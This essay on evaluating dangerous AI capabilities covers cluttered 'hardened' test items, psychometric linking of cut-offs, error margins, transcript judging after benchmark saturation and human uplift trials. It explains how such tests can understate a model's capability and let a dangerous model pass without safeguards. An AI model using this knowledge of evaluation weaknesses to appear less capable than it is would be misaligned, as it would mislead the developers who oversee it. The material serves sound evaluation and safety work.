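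That seems too strong. Each set had only 14 to 45 questions, so chance would produce some disagreement in both directions. The excess of 102 over 30 is 72 results, or about 10%, and 62 of those 72 come from exam C. The students' real results also depended on both kinds of question together, and 75% of the students passed exam C as a whole. Unlike in the Adelaide experiment, the questions were not matched in content, so the flawed questions in exam C may have covered harder topics.

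Exam C is still a useful warning about setting cut-offs. The teachers gave the two sets almost the same pass mark, 58% and 59%, but students averaged 15 points lower on the flawed set. The teachers had judged the questions before the exam, without any results, and did not foresee the extra difficulty. Biologists who read a set of hardened items and propose a cut-off could easily make the same mistake. A cut-off set too high in this way hurts medical students who deserved to pass, and it may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

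### Whether clutter belongs in a test of misuse

A developer could defend the cluttered biology test by arguing that real misuse also involves irrelevant or unclear information. A model that breaks into a company's network has to search through thousands of irrelevant files, and a beginner with a failed experiment may describe it badly. If the model can't cope with such material, it is less dangerous than its score on plain questions suggests. The same argument justifies including legal boilerplate in a test of contract review.

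The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker will try to get the model's best performance. OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". An attacker can often remove clutter before asking a question, or ask again. In the first example, the model got past the clutter 75% of the time. If its failures are independent, it will get past the clutter at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. If the user can also tell when an answer is wrong, the model's effective score rises from 56% to 74%, close to its original score of 75%. Retrying would help less if some passages misled the model every time.

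Training can also reduce a model's difficulty with cluttered problems. In the GSM-DC experiment, a small model trained on cluttered problems scored about twice as high on them as a copy trained on clean ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could try similar training, so a developer shouldn't count this difficulty as lasting protection.

Clutter belongs in the test if the attacker couldn't remove it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers help to "novice" actors, who may not know which details of a failed experiment matter, so the test can reasonably include rambling or incomplete descriptions. Part of its Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers finding and exploiting flaws "without human intervention", so no one would be there to clean up the files. An unusual answer format belongs in neither test, since no attacker would require one. Even when clutter is realistic, the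 developer also needs the score on plain items, because better tools or a little training could raise the score on cluttered items to that level.

### Carrying a cut-off over to the new test

A developer who replaces an old test with hardened items can't keep the old percentage as the cut-off, even if a builder has checked the items. Educational testers face a similar problem whenever they replace an exam. They solve it by linking, which means finding the score on the new exam that corresponds to a given score on the old one.

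Linking is easiest if the builder leaves some items unaltered and includes them in both forms. A common rule of thumb is that these anchor items should make up at least a fifth of the test. They should cover the same topics as the other items, and some must be hard enough for strong models to fail, because the builder can't compare the two forms using anchors that every model gets right. Adding older, weaker models helps with a saturated test, though they may also be worse at handling clutter.

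The same models and the same experts should then take both forms, but no expert should see both versions of an item, and half the experts should take the new form first. Several of the models should have abilities close to the cut-off, because an error there would change a decision.

With the Rasch model, the link is a simple shift. An anchor item should have the same difficulty in both forms, so any average difference between its two estimates comes from the scales having different zero points:

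θ(old scale) = θ(new scale) + average anchor difficulty in the old form − average anchor difficulty in the new form

For example, take an old form whose items all have a difficulty of 0 and a cut-off of 70%, which corresponds to an ability of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If the hardened items have a difficulty of 0.80 on the same scale, a model with that ability will score

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.85 − 0.80))) = 51%.

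The new cut-off is therefore 51%. If the developer kept the cut-off at 70%, a model would need an ability of 1.65 to reach it, enough to score 84% on the old form.

To check the link, the developer should also have experts set a cut-off from scratch. Downing's medical schools used a version of Leo Nedelsky's method for multiple-choice questions, in which judges decide which wrong options a barely passing student could reject. If that student could reject three of five options, the question adds 1/2 to the expected score, because the student would guess between the remaining two. For other kinds of item, judges can directly estimate the chance that a borderline test-taker succeeds, as in the method named after William Angoff. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the borderline test-taker is a model barely capable enough to help an attacker, which is harder to picture than a borderline student.

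To avoid what happened with exam C, the judges should first answer a sample of items themselves without seeing the key. They should then see how models and other experts did before setting a cut-off. If their cut-off differs much from the linked one, the developer should use the lower of the two until someone explains the difference.

Developers should compare the cut-off with the best score they can get from the model. OpenAI's framework calls for the strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses, the best available tools, and further training if the company plans to release the weights. For a hardened test, the model should also practise the format on unrelated material first. OpenAI still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what users may later achieve.

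A rule-out decision also needs a margin for error. Imagine a hardened test with 200 items and a cut-off of 60%. A score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the link adds an error of 3 points and the experts' judgement another 4, and the three are independent, the combined standard error is

√(3.5² + 3² + 4²) = 6.1 points.

To be about 95% confident that a model is below the cut-off, the developer would need it to score 50% or less, which is 1.645 × 6.1 = 10 points below the cut-off. This margin allows only for random errors and doesn't correct for clutter that affects the model more than the people.

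The developer should publish the plain and hardened scores together, with the experts' scores on both, and say in advance which result will trigger action. For a rule-out test, the cautious policy is to investigate when a model passes the cut-off on either form. If each form has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, this policy raises the overall chance of a false alarm to 19%. That may be acceptable when the first response is further testing rather than a halt in development.

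### When linking fails

Linking works only if both forms measure the same capability, and in the cluttered biology test they don't. Hardening lowered the experts' score from 70% to 66%, a drop of 0.18 logits, and the model's from 75% to 56%, a drop of 0.86 logits. If the builder links the forms using the experts' results, the old cut-off of 70% becomes 66%, and the model falls below it. If the builder uses the model's results, the cut-off becomes 50%, and the model is above it.

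Psychometricians expect a link to be about the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data, a property they call population invariance. A builder can check this by calculating the link separately for experts and for models, and for different model families. If the resulting links differ by more than chance would explain, no single conversion is right for every group.

The correlation between the two forms is another check. Random error lowers this correlation even when both forms measure the same thing, so testers correct for it:

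corrected correlation = r / √(r₁r₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two forms, or how consistently each ranks the same test-takers. For the standard and flawed questions in exam C, Downing's figures give a corrected correlation of 0.45 / √(0.55 × 0.62) = 0.77, compared with 0.89 for exam A and 0.90 for exam B. A value close to 1 means that both forms rank people the same way, so the standard and flawed questions in exam C appear to have measured partly different things.

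These corrections are imprecise. For exam D, the formula gives about 1.16, which is impossible for a true correlation, and Downing reports it as 1. Downing also subtracts the square of the corrected correlation from 1 to estimate the share of variance that the flaws caused, which gives 41% for exam C. But different topics would also lower the correlation, so some of the 41% may not come from flaws. For language models, the builder should calculate the correlation only among models of similar overall strength, so that large differences in size don't inflate it.

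A corrected correlation of 1 isn't enough to justify a link either. If clutter lowers every model's performance by 0.86 logits and every expert's by 0.18, the models will rank in the same order on both forms, and so will the experts, but comparisons between models and experts will still be wrong.

When linking fails, the builder can remove the irrelevant difficulty and try again, or treat the hardened form as a new test that needs its own evidence and cut-off. In the meantime, the old result should stand, so a model that passed the old cut-off should keep its safeguards unless someone shows that shortcuts or faulty items explain its score.

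### Alternatives to hardening

Some saturated tests don't need hardening. If the cut-off is 70% and new models score 95%, the test can no longer rank them, but it still shows that none of them can be ruled out as dangerous. The developer can add safeguards, or look for a different kind of evidence if it believes the test overstates the danger. A harder test is useful only if the capability that matters is above the level the old items can measure.

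Another option is to keep the old items and look at how models solve them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests this approach on earlier models and benchmarks. The researchers called an item saturated if the three strongest models of the previous six months had all solved it. A language model judge then compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of how two models had worked, and saw only correct solutions to saturated items. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well each new model would do on the harder items.

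For 16 models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts. The baseline was weak, though, because it assumed that every new model had the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better. A baseline that assumed steady progress would probably have had a smaller error. Within individual domains, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

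The method also failed in a way that would be dangerous for a rule-out test. It did worst when a new kind of model appeared, which is when a developer most needs a reliable warning. When the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, the judge underestimated the mathematical ability of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If discrimination is 1, the method would predict a 50% chance of success on an item that such a model would solve 89 to 95% of the time. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts roughly halved the squared error but left it far higher than for other models.

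Judging transcripts still has advantages over hardening. Because nobody rewrites the items, it adds no clutter and can't break an answer key. It also takes few enough resources to repeat for every model. A developer can do it better than outsiders because it has its own models' full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning more than tripled the squared error in coding. A prediction of high ability could be a good reason to investigate further, but a low one shouldn't be enough to rule a capability out.

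The most direct alternative is to have people attempt a realistic task with and without a model's help. These studies, often called uplift trials, come closest to what the thresholds describe. OpenAI's High level for biology, for instance, depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. According to METR, Anthropic ran such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI lists laboratory studies among the "deep dives" it can use to check its automated tests. Participants can rephrase questions, ignore bad advice and try again, so the result reflects how people would deal with clutter in practice.

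Precise trials need many participants. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, and about 36 in each group for a rise from 20% to 50%. With ten people per group, as in Reflection AI's planning exercise, the true success rate with the model's help could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence) even if none of the ten succeeds. Participants must also work on harmless substitutes for a weapon, and they may be less skilled or less persistent than a real attacker. By the time a long study ends, the developer may have a stronger model.

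In cybersecurity, a developer can sometimes test the capability directly instead of using a stand-in. If a model finds an unknown flaw in well-protected software and writes a working attack without help, it has demonstrated much of what the Critical threshold describes. But a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the model can't do it.

Trials are too slow to run for every model, but developers could use them to check the cut-offs of faster tests. A trial could include several models with different scores on the plain and hardened forms. If people start to succeed with models that score 55% on the hardened form, a cut-off of 66% is too high, whatever the experts scored.
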